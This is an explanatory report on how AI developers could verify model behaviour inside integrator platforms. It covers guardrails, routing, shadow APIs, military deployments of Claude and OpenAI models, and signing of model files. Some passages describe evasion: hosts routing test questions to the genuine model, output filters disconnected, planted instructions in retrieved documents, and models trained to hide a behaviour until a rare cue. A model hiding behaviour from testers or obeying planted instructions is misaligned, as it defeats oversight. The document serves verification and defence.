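# Can AI developers verify how their models behave inside third-party integrator platforms?

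## What integrators change and what a developer would need to verify

AI developers train large language models and set the terms on which others may use them. They reach many of their users through integrators, which are companies that stand between the developer and the end user, such as a cloud provider that rents out access to a model, a software firm that builds a chatbot on it, or a phone maker that ships it in a handset. A host is an integrator that runs the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) on its own or rented machines. The wrapper is everything an integrator puts around the model, including written instructions, filters and screens.

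Developers build safeguards (measures against harmful behaviour or use) and test their models with them in place. An integrator can keep, loosen or remove these safeguards, and may do so without noticing. The developer usually cannot see what runs on the integrator's machines, so it has to rely on the integrator's word unless other evidence exists. The evidence it would need depends on where in the product each safeguard sits.

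### The model and the system around it

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a "model" as the product of training alone, meaning a neural network's structure and its weights. A "system" is an application built on that model, with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can underlie many systems with quite different risks. When OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone can download, it titled the accompanying document *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) instead of using its usual term "system card", because other parties would build and maintain the systems.

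Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who receives the weights also receives the refusals. Other safeguards are guardrails, separate programs that check inputs, outputs or the actions a model proposes, and these are not part of the weights. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that some companies using the models will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections around the models it serves itself. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune them, that is, train them further on new examples. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that determined attackers could remove the refusals this way, and that it has no means of revoking access once the weights are released.

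This division works badly for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. For verification, system prompts belong with the wrapper, because an integrator can rewrite one in a minute and the change leaves no trace in the model's weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead lists careful system prompts as a model-level safeguard, alongside fine-tuning.

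### One request, step by step

Suppose a gas boiler maker offers a support chatbot. A software firm built the chatbot, which calls a model hosted by a cloud company. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for a customer service chatbot, in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a third adds guardrails and company knowledge, and the user's interaction personalises it. A customer tells the chatbot that their boiler keeps shutting itself off and asks how to restart it.

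The customer controls little besides the wording of the message. Before the message reaches the model, the host or the software firm can run an input guardrail, typically a classifier that looks for abuse, personal data or attempts to override the model's instructions. Microsoft, whose Foundry service hosts models for other companies, lets those companies set how severe content must be to trigger such a check, but only companies it has approved may turn the checks off for models that Azure sells directly. Even when a check runs, it can miss content, as classifiers trained on English do with Hindi, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

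Next, the software firm's code adds a system prompt instructing the model to answer only questions about boilers and to tell anyone who smells gas to leave the house. The matching safeguard in the weights is a trained ranking of instructions by source. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to put system messages above the application developer's messages, and those above the user's. OpenAI also separates a small set of hard rules, which neither integrators nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults that they can change. How reliably a model follows the ranking depends on its training. A company that runs an open-weight model itself also writes the system message, which ranks highest.

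The chatbot then searches the boiler maker's documents and pastes the best matches into the prompt. The boiler maker controls the documents' content, and the software firm controls the search. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of a widely used guardrail library, describes a separate check at this point to filter retrieved passages. Access rights must also be set for each document, so that a customer's question does not retrieve a manual meant for technicians. Retrieved text can also contain planted instructions. One defence, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits to the programmer Simon Willison, uses two models. One handles the untrusted documents and returns only a structured summary, while the other has access to the tools and never receives the raw text. This defence requires a second model call, and only the application's builder can install it.

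The model may not receive the whole assembled prompt. OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* describes an optional feature that shortens an overlong prompt by removing or truncating messages from the middle. If the removed text included an earlier safety warning, the model never receives it.

The host controls the step at which the model itself runs. It chooses which weights to load and at what numerical precision, since lower precision saves memory and money. The software firm requests sampling settings, such as temperature, which governs how often the model departs from its most probable next word, but the host's software may not honour them. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), a study of how to identify models from very short answers, had to exclude some services because their hosts ignored an instruction to turn off the model's reasoning mode. Trained refusals also act at this step, and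 they depend on the weights as loaded, including any earlier changes to them.

The model may answer by proposing a tool call, for example to look up the boiler's serial number or book an engineer. A tool call is only text until the software firm's code executes it, so a guardrail can intervene before then. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) argues that most production guardrails sit between the model and the user and concentrate on harmful text. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) likewise says that input and output filters do not protect tool use. Under Microsoft's rules, when a customer assigns a guardrail to an agent (a model set up to act through tools), it fully replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. Microsoft confirms that if the agent's guardrail checks for violent content only at input and output, tool calls and the tools' responses are not scanned for violence.

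An output guardrail, which the host or the software firm may operate, then classifies the finished answer. It can check whether the answer contains harmful content, follows the required format, or is supported by the retrieved documents. After that, the software firm's interface displays the text, perhaps shortened or mixed with its own wording. Neumann and Singh count such changes of presentation among the ways a component can alter a system's behaviour. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's checkpoints don't extend past the output filter, so an interface that cuts the last line of an answer could remove a safety warning, and no later guardrail would detect it.

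Each company in this chain typically sees and controls only the components it manages, as Neumann and Singh point out. Publishing the weights does not help much, because the wrapper around an open model can stay closed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while the companies that adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable.

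### Kinds of integrator

The boiler chatbot involves two integrators, or three if the boiler maker adjusts anything itself. The main kinds of integrator are listed below, and one company can be several kinds at once.

- A cloud host serves models, including closed ones whose weights the developer keeps private, on its own infrastructure and under an agreement with the developer. Microsoft's Azure does this for OpenAI's models.
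- A host of open weights downloads a published model and runs it. It may have no relationship with the developer beyond a licence.
- A router passes each request on to one of several hosts. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* says that the service chooses by measured price, speed and reliability unless the customer specifies otherwise.
- An application builder writes the product that people use, and with it most of the wrapper.
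- A government contractor builds the model into a system for a public agency, in some cases on a network that the developer cannot enter.
- A device maker ships the model inside a product, where it may run without any connection to the developer. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.
- An undisclosed reseller, or shadow API, sells access to a developer's official model without documenting where the access comes from. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.)

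*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) coined the term for services that sell access on their own credentials, hide their upstream route and get around the developer's regional restrictions. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials, stolen credit cards and unprotected support bots as sources of those credentials. A reseller could therefore sell access through the boiler maker's chatbot without the boiler maker knowing.

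### Five claims

"The model behaves properly inside the product" bundles together several statements that need different evidence. Five of them recur throughout the subject.

| Claim | What it asserts | For the boiler chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The right weights produced the answer | The host runs the developer's model and no cheaper substitute |
| Configuration | The model ran with the right settings | Precision, temperature and system prompt are as agreed |
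| Safeguard execution | The required checks ran | The input and output guardrails scanned this exchange |
| Coverage | All traffic took the verified path | No customer's request went by another route |
| Outcome | The product behaves acceptably | The customer gets safe and correct advice |

The document search could wrongly return a technicians' manual that explains how to bypass the flame sensor during a bench test, and the model could turn this into clear instructions for the customer. The output guardrail would find nothing, because it checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The answer would even pass a check against its sources, since the manual does contain the procedure. Identity, configuration, safeguard execution and coverage would all hold, but the customer would have learned how to disable a safety device on a gas appliance.

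Guardrails also make mistakes. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to prove that a particular guardrail ran, then measured how well guardrails worked. Llama Guard 3, an open content filter, caught 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their test. This result supports their warning against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

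The other claims can fail just as easily. Bruckner observes that when a request names a model and gets text back, nothing in the exchange shows that the named model wrote the text. Good answers don't prove it either, because a cheap substitute may handle boiler questions perfectly well. Coverage is probably the easiest claim to overlook. OpenRouter lets customers list fallback models, and by default any error from the preferred model, including a moderation flag, can trigger the switch. The example in its documentation lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and MythoMax, a small open-weight model, second. With such a list, requests that a safeguard has just stopped are the most likely to leave the verified path.

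Checks also cover only the period in which they are run. Zhang and colleagues caution that a service that passes their checks in one period may have changed its model by the next.

### Hashes, signatures and who has to prove what

Most verification methods have a prover, which makes a claim and supplies evidence, and a verifier, which checks the evidence. Here, the integrator is usually the prover and the developer is the verifier, but other parties can fill these roles. In Jin and colleagues' work, the company behind an agent is the prover and the agent's users are the verifiers.

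Nearly all of this evidence uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any size. The US standards institute NIST approves only hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a string chosen in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same string. A common hash function reduces the larger gpt-oss model, which takes up about 61 gibibytes, to 64 characters, and changing a single weight would produce a different string. Two parties can therefore check whether their copies of a large file match by comparing these strings.

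A digital signature shows who vouches for a file, which a hash alone does not. The signer computes a value from the file's hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, the recipient can detect unauthorised changes, confirm the signer's identity, and later show a third party that the signature is genuine. The last property is useful in a contract dispute, where an integrator might otherwise deny a statement it had made.

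Neither tool can verify what the boiler customer receives. A valid signature on a weights file shows who signed it and that the file has not changed since, but the host may keep the signed file on disk while running a different model. To check which model is running, a developer needs evidence about the machine itself, such as remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of the code loaded on it.

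### Mistakes and evasion

RFC Editor's *The AES-CMAC Algorithm*, a specification for protecting data with a secret key, explains that an ordinary checksum detects only accidental changes, while a keyed code can also detect deliberate ones. This is because someone who alters the data on purpose can recompute the checksum to match, but cannot recompute the keyed code without the key.

Integrators make many honest mistakes. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a method for checking a host's outputs for problems that include infrastructure bugs as well as malicious tampering. Microsoft says some controls in its own product do not yet work for agents, so a customer who adds one to an agent's guardrail gets no protection from it. Such mistakes have the same effect whether or not anyone is testing, which makes them comparatively easy to find.

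A company that wants to escape detection can treat test questions differently from the rest of its traffic. Bruckner sorts hosts that secretly substitute a model into three grades. An oblivious host swaps the model without checking incoming prompts. A filtering host recognises known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, so the developer's results can be accurate for those questions but not represent other traffic. An emulating host tries to imitate the genuine model's answers to any short question of the kind the test uses. Bruckner thinks emulation defeats itself, because matching a model's answers on arbitrary prompts amounts to running the model. That seems right for identity, but a host could run the genuine weights and pass every identity test with the wrapper's output filter disconnected.

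A method that reliably catches bugs may therefore miss every evader who knows how it works, so its detection rate means little unless we know which kind of integrator it was tested against. When a service's outputs do not match the official model's, Zhang and colleagues decline to infer a motive. Unstable operations can make behaviour diverge even when the model is unchanged. A fingerprint that matches a different model is evidence of substitution, but it does not prove substitution or establish what the operator intended.

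## What developers can see and control on each deployment route

A developer needs outside evidence only about the parts of a product that it does not run itself. How much of the product it does not run depends on the deployment route, meaning how the model gets from the developer to its users. The routes differ in who holds the weights, who runs the safeguards and who can read the traffic (the prompts and answers). The table has two rows for classified government work because OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made very different arrangements with the same customer.

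| Route | Who holds the weights | Who runs the safeguards | Who can read the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer around the model, the integrator around the product | The developer, within its privacy terms, and the integrator |
| Large cloud platform | Usually the platform | The platform and its customer; the developer's classifiers run only by agreement | Usually the platform and its customer |
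| Classified network (Anthropic's Claude Gov) | The government or its contractors | The government's side, apart from what Anthropic trained into the model | The government's side |
| Classified cloud (OpenAI's 2026 agreement) | A cloud deployment, with no copies on edge devices | OpenAI | OpenAI's classifiers process it; the published terms leave open what its staff can read |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

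### The developer's own API

On its own API, the developer loads the weights and sets the numerical precision, so it doesn't need to verify the model's identity or most of the configuration. It also runs its own checks on each request. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the US military, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept.

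If the software firm behind the boiler chatbot called the developer's API directly, the developer would receive the whole assembled prompt, including the system prompt and the pasted pages of the manual. It could notice that the instruction about smelling gas was missing. It would learn much less about what happened before the request and after the response. If the firm's own input filter blocked a message, the developer would receive no request. If the interface cut off the last line of an answer, the developer's copy would still contain that line. If the model proposed booking an engineer, the developer would find out whether the firm's code made the booking only if the firm sent the result back in a later request.

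The developer also can't tell what share of a platform's requests it sees, because requests that fail over to another company's model never reach it. It can see accounts more easily than the people using them. One account may serve thousands of boiler owners, and a shadow API's account may look like any other busy customer's. How far back the developer can look depends on its data retention terms.

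### Cloud platforms

Developers lack direct access to most of this information when a large cloud platform hosts their models. In 2025 Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that developers deliver their models into accounts run by Amazon staff and cannot enter those accounts or read the prompts. Microsoft gave a similar assurance about the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure.

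Who holds the weights can vary by model, even on the same platform. When Claude became available on Microsoft Foundry in late 2025, it ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft provided access and billing. The company processing a Foundry customer's prompts could therefore depend on the model the customer chose. On Google Cloud, Google is both host and developer of Gemini, but only the host of Claude. Platforms revise these terms, so anyone relying on them has to check the current terms for each model.

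The developer's classifiers are not part of the model's weights, so the developer has to supply them separately. The platform then has to run them on each request and decide who receives the results. The platform may also have its own filters. Microsoft approves which customers may turn off Foundry's checks, so a developer whose models Azure sells would need Microsoft's records to know which customers had turned them off.

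In 2025, Anthropic's commercial safeguards reached a customer through other companies, and adjusting them took those companies' cooperation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with third-party partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The agency could not have determined from a refusal alone whether the model's training or a separate classifier was responsible.

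### Downloadable weights

A developer that releases downloadable weights does not have a complete list of the model's hosts. It can study the original model, but it learns nothing about a particular copy unless the host offers evidence or sells access that the developer can test. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce it only after learning of a breach, probably from a customer, a journalist or the host itself.

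A developer whose closed model is delivered into a classified network is in a similar position. It knows who the customer is and has a contract with someone in the chain, but it may know no more about what happens to the model from day to day.

### Claude Gov

The military's use of Claude is unusually well documented because both sides filed sworn declarations in court. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Department got the models through Anthropic's partner platforms, and some defence contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government.

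According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after delivering it to the Department or a prime contractor. Anthropic also cannot view the Department's prompts. The deployed model is static, so it does not degrade or change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces it.

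Before a new model goes into use, the cloud providers and the Department run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but it does not run or supervise the evaluation.

Of the three layers of protection on commercial Claude, the government deployment keeps the training, which is part of the weights. The real-time layer is reduced to a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. Someone on the government's side could presumably use the scores to look for misuse, but Anthropic, whose policy defines misuse, cannot read them.

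That policy was the third layer. The version for the Department's platform partners was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two uses that became known as Anthropic's red lines. Lin found that the policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technological means of enforcing it.

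Anthropic could therefore vouch for the model it handed over, but for very little that happened afterward. It had to rely on the customer or a contractor to confirm that the right version was running, the monitor was still on and nobody had crossed a red line.

Much of this account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in appearing powerless, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government and its contractors run those systems and were well placed to contradict the declaration, and they didn't. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in a declaration that the company was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed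 only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Department's true concern. This retreat supports the account more strongly than Ramasamy's declaration does alone.

### The Maduro operation

Press accounts of the US military raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 gave a different impression of what Anthropic could see. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later appeals court opinion, media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about its technology's role in the raid. Other press accounts quoted sources who said that Anthropic had high visibility into how the military used Claude. Anthropic denied asking Palantir about the operation.

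The Department built part of its case on this episode. Michael declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Department's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. The Northern District of California found that the administrative record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. The government did not dispute that, before the Department acted against Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that operation.

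These accounts are hard to reconcile. "High visibility" might mean that officials and partners kept Anthropic informed in conversation, which would not require access to prompts, but that is a guess. The court record deserves more weight on the technical question because the opposing party had the means and motive to rebut it. The record does not establish whether anyone at Anthropic asked Palantir about the raid.

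If an executive did ask, that would be evidence against high visibility, since a company that could read the traffic would have had less need to question a contractor. Asking was also nearly the only check Anthropic had. The Department then cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, which gives other developers a reason not to ask.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

The contract dispute that ended Anthropic's arrangement was over permitted uses of Claude. The Department wanted the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines, and on 26 February 2026 it publicly refused to drop them. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work.

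OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published a day later, describes a deployment that gives the developer much more control. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates and has full discretion over its safety stack, which includes classifiers it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". The company has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It says the architecture "will enable us to independently verify" that the Department does not cross them.

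Because OpenAI would run the classifiers itself, it would know that they ran and could change them when it discovered a new kind of misuse. Anthropic lacked these abilities. OpenAI has written that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The facts in Anthropic's own lawsuit largely support this, although Claude Gov kept its safety training.

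Recognising a breach is harder than running a classifier. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but bars the Department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Language added on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially acquired personal data. A classifier could flag a request to track a named American, but it would struggle with a request to merge two lists of addresses, because whether that is a breach depends on whose addresses they are, how the analyst got them and what the merged list is for. The ban also covers only intentional surveillance, and a prompt may not reveal the analyst's intention. An analyst could also copy an answer into another system that OpenAI's classifiers do not cover.

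OpenAI argues that its deployment architecture prevents its models from being used in fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model to run on an edge device, meaning a computer in or near the weapon, and the agreement excludes such deployments. This is persuasive for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less so for a weapon with a reliable link, or for a model in a data centre that picks targets for other machines to strike. In those cases OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract. The remedy it names for a breach is ending the contract.

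In a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". The news site The Information obtained the memo, and the government later put it into the court record. Amodei wrote it before OpenAI published its fuller description. OpenAI's post, last updated on 2 March, answers an earlier public statement by Anthropic, not the memo, which became public on 4 March. The post says the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. On weapons, it repeats the point about edge devices.

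The post does not give enough detail to decide between them. It leaves out what share of traffic the classifiers examine, how often they catch a staged violation, and whether the cleared researchers can read a flagged exchange. "Theater" seems too strong for a system in which the developer runs live checks. But OpenAI was writing one day after reaching the deal. It described verification it expected to be able to do and reported no results.

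### The supplier as a risk

The Pentagon saw developer control as a risk. A military that depends on a model has good reason to worry if the supplier can monitor, restrict or switch off that model, even if the supplier's motives are honourable. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The memo also described the model as a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

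Michael also objected to Anthropic's role in decision-making. He said Anthropic's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Even so, a commander would understandably not want to have to call a software company during an operation.

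Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled against the designation under the narrower law, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read that law as aimed at covert acts and saw no reason to expect any from Anthropic. Lin also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

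The Department's conduct also fitted poorly with a real fear of sabotage. It had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the usage restrictions were already in place. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal.

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read this law to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department cannot use old versions forever. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation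 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

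The majority's point about new versions is sound, but it applies to every developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during oral argument, and that description would fit any rival's model equally well. The Department can test a new model before using it, and Lin noted that the record did not explain why such tests would miss drift or hidden bias. But a developer could hide a behaviour from those tests by training the model to show it only after a cue that testers are unlikely to try. So neither the developer nor the customer can fully check the other.

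OpenAI's agreement suggests that the Department will accept considerable supplier control. The Department signed it even though a company that runs and updates classifiers around a live model seems to have more day-to-day influence than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The D.C. Circuit majority said that the Department excluded Anthropic because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential. On that reading, the Department cares less about a developer's technical access than about whether the developer claims a right to say no.

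The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's earlier preliminary injunction in April, but the appeal was paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled. ABC News reported that Lin's August decision was still in effect on the day of the D.C. ruling. Both cases could face years of appeals, according to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny.

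Anthropic's best defence in court was that it could not see or change anything, so developers have an incentive not to build ways to verify military deployments, because the ability to do so could be used as evidence against them. However, a developer can monitor a deployment without being able to control it. The Claude Gov monitor scored prompts but could not intervene, and a modified version could have sent Anthropic a monthly count of high scores without revealing any prompts. A classified customer might refuse even that, because a count could reveal when operations were under way. It might more readily accept a hardware report showing only which model and safeguards a machine had loaded.

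## Signatures and provenance records for model files

A hardware report of what a machine has loaded is useful only if the developer knows which files should be there. Software publishers have long had to show which files are theirs and how they made them, and AI developers are now adapting the same methods to model weights.

### How software publishers prove where a program came from

The simplest method is a signed release, in which the publisher posts a digital signature beside the download. The signature contains no information about the build, the earlier step in which the publisher's machines turn source code into a finished program. It also fails if an attacker gets the signing key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites the SolarWinds incident as a case of attackers signing malicious files.

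A provenance statement is a signed record that identifies a file and describes how it was built. A common format, in-toto, lists files and their hashes alongside claims about the files, such as which source code and build process produced them.

The value of such a statement depends on who could have written it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a build security framework, grades builds on this basis. According to SLSA's *Build*, provenance at level 1 is trivial to forge, though it catches honest mistakes such as building from the wrong version of the source. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the statement, so forging one takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps, which puts forgery beyond most attackers. According to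 SLSA, level 2 should deter people who face legal or financial risk, which probably includes most integrators that could lose a contract.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, addresses key theft by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that expire almost at once. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models. The developer's training software proves its identity through an existing login system and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the developer ships proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires. The developer can also watch the log for signatures made in its name, which stops a rogue insider from quietly releasing a model under the company's name. Google (2025) adds that the log prevents anyone from showing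 different users different versions of supposedly the same release.

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components, or a "list of ingredients," as the US National Security Agency called it when announcing updated guidance in July (NSA, 2026). If a component has a security flaw, companies can search these lists to find the affected products. The list's accuracy depends on its author, and a signature identifies the author without confirming that the list is accurate.

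Reproducible builds require the least trust in the publisher. *Reproducible Build*, from the industry body Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines them as builds that anyone with the same source code can repeat to get bit-for-bit identical files. Several outsiders can then rebuild a program, compare hashes and investigate any difference. Making a build reproducible takes work, because folder names, file permissions and the order in which parallel tasks finish can all change the result. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that the tools for the Go programming language have come out identical on every type of machine since August 2023, but only after engineers removed ten sources of variation. One of the ten was a default setting for arithmetic on Arm processors, and a similar setting causes problems for models.

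### Signing a model, step by step

A model release is a folder containing the weights, often in several pieces, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. If the developer signed each file separately, a user would have to collect and check many signatures, and could still end up with genuine files that don't belong together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents OMS, a format that covers the whole folder with one signature through a five-step process.

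1. The developer's signing program hashes every file. It can split very large files into portions and hash them in parallel.
2. The program writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest, in a fixed format.
3. It signs the manifest, using either Sigstore or a conventional key.
4. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file beside the model, which leaves the model's own files untouched.
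5. The host downloads both, checks that it trusts the signer and that the signature is valid, then recomputes the hashes from the files on its disk and compares them with the manifest.

CoSAI recommends making the final check immediately before the host loads the weights into memory, since files can change in storage. It also recommends that developers sign as early as possible, because a signature made at publication will be valid even if an insider altered the model between training and publication.

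CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim a developer might sign. An integrity claim covers only the hash, a provenance claim covers how the developer made the model and from what inputs, and a property claim might give the model's score on a safety test. Signing a claim doesn't make it true, so CoSAI's approach is to let each user decide which signers to believe, and to stop believing a signer who turns out to have lied. So far, OMS mainly handles integrity claims. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the accompanying software, still lists signed model cards (summaries of a model's training, uses and test results) as a future addition.

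NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs models just before publication, which leaves the gap that worries CoSAI. NVIDIA also signs other developers' models in the catalogue, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Verifying that model's signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but users have to rely on NVIDIA's claim that they came from Meta. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a Llama version labelled "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that at least one file differs from Meta's original release.

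Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions also check a different copy from the one in use. NVIDIA distributes models through containers, which are software packages that download the model files they need and compare them with built-in checksums. To verify a signature, the user looks up which version the container uses, downloads that version into a separate folder with the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the verification program on the new download. Success shows that the catalogue holds the right files, but the copy that the container loads has passed only the checksum test.

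### Records that cover more than the weights

CycloneDX, a format for bills of materials, has a machine learning version called ML-BOM. Ecma International now publishes CycloneDX 1.7 as a standard that covers models, claims about them and the supporting evidence. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued guidance on what a bill of materials for a model should contain. It recommends recording the model's producer, version, hash and lineage, including any earlier model it was fine-tuned from. It also recommends describing the system around the model, including its data flows and its input and output filters.

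The boiler chatbot's software firm could therefore list its guardrails next to its model. The guidance is voluntary, however, and under it, authors who cannot access the model file should record its hash as unknown. A firm that rents a closed model through an API would have to do this. The working group also warns that a bill of materials does not secure a supply chain unless companies connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. The more basic problem for a developer is that the integrator writes the list, which can still include a filter long after somebody has switched it off.

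*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. The training record contains one hash that depends on every document in the training set. The record for the weights includes the hash of the training record, and a quantized copy has a record that refers to the original weights. A deployment record ties the model to a signing key on the host's servers. The host signs each answer with that key and includes hashes of the prompt and the weights, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data.

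For a developer, the chain is weakest at deployment. The host's software records the hash of the weights, so a dishonest host could enter the genuine hash while running a cheaper model. Sharif's deployment record can include a hardware report that could expose this. But in the March 2026 version, the procedure for auditing the full chain checks only signatures and matching hashes, not the hardware report. The proposal is a draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. A second version appeared in August, still as an individual submission that no IETF group had adopted.

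These records are useful only if somebody checks them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that examines each model, dataset or software package before an organisation uses it in training or deployment. The gate checks the file format, verifies signatures and provenance statements, and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records why. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The files have no identified signer, and their format allows hidden code to run when a program opens them. The gate quarantines the files and lists what is missing. If the organisation also opens them in an isolated test environment and they try to contact an outside server, the gate can block them.

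An organisation could set a stricter policy of admitting only items with valid provenance statements, but it would probably have to reject many public models, since Tan and colleagues do not assume that signed provenance is generally available. Their paper sets out a position and a plan for testing it, but reports no results yet. They accept that static scanning cannot fully detect backdoors, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare cue. The gate also protects the organisation that runs it, and a developer would learn from an integrator's gate only if the integrator shared the records.

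### Quantized copies

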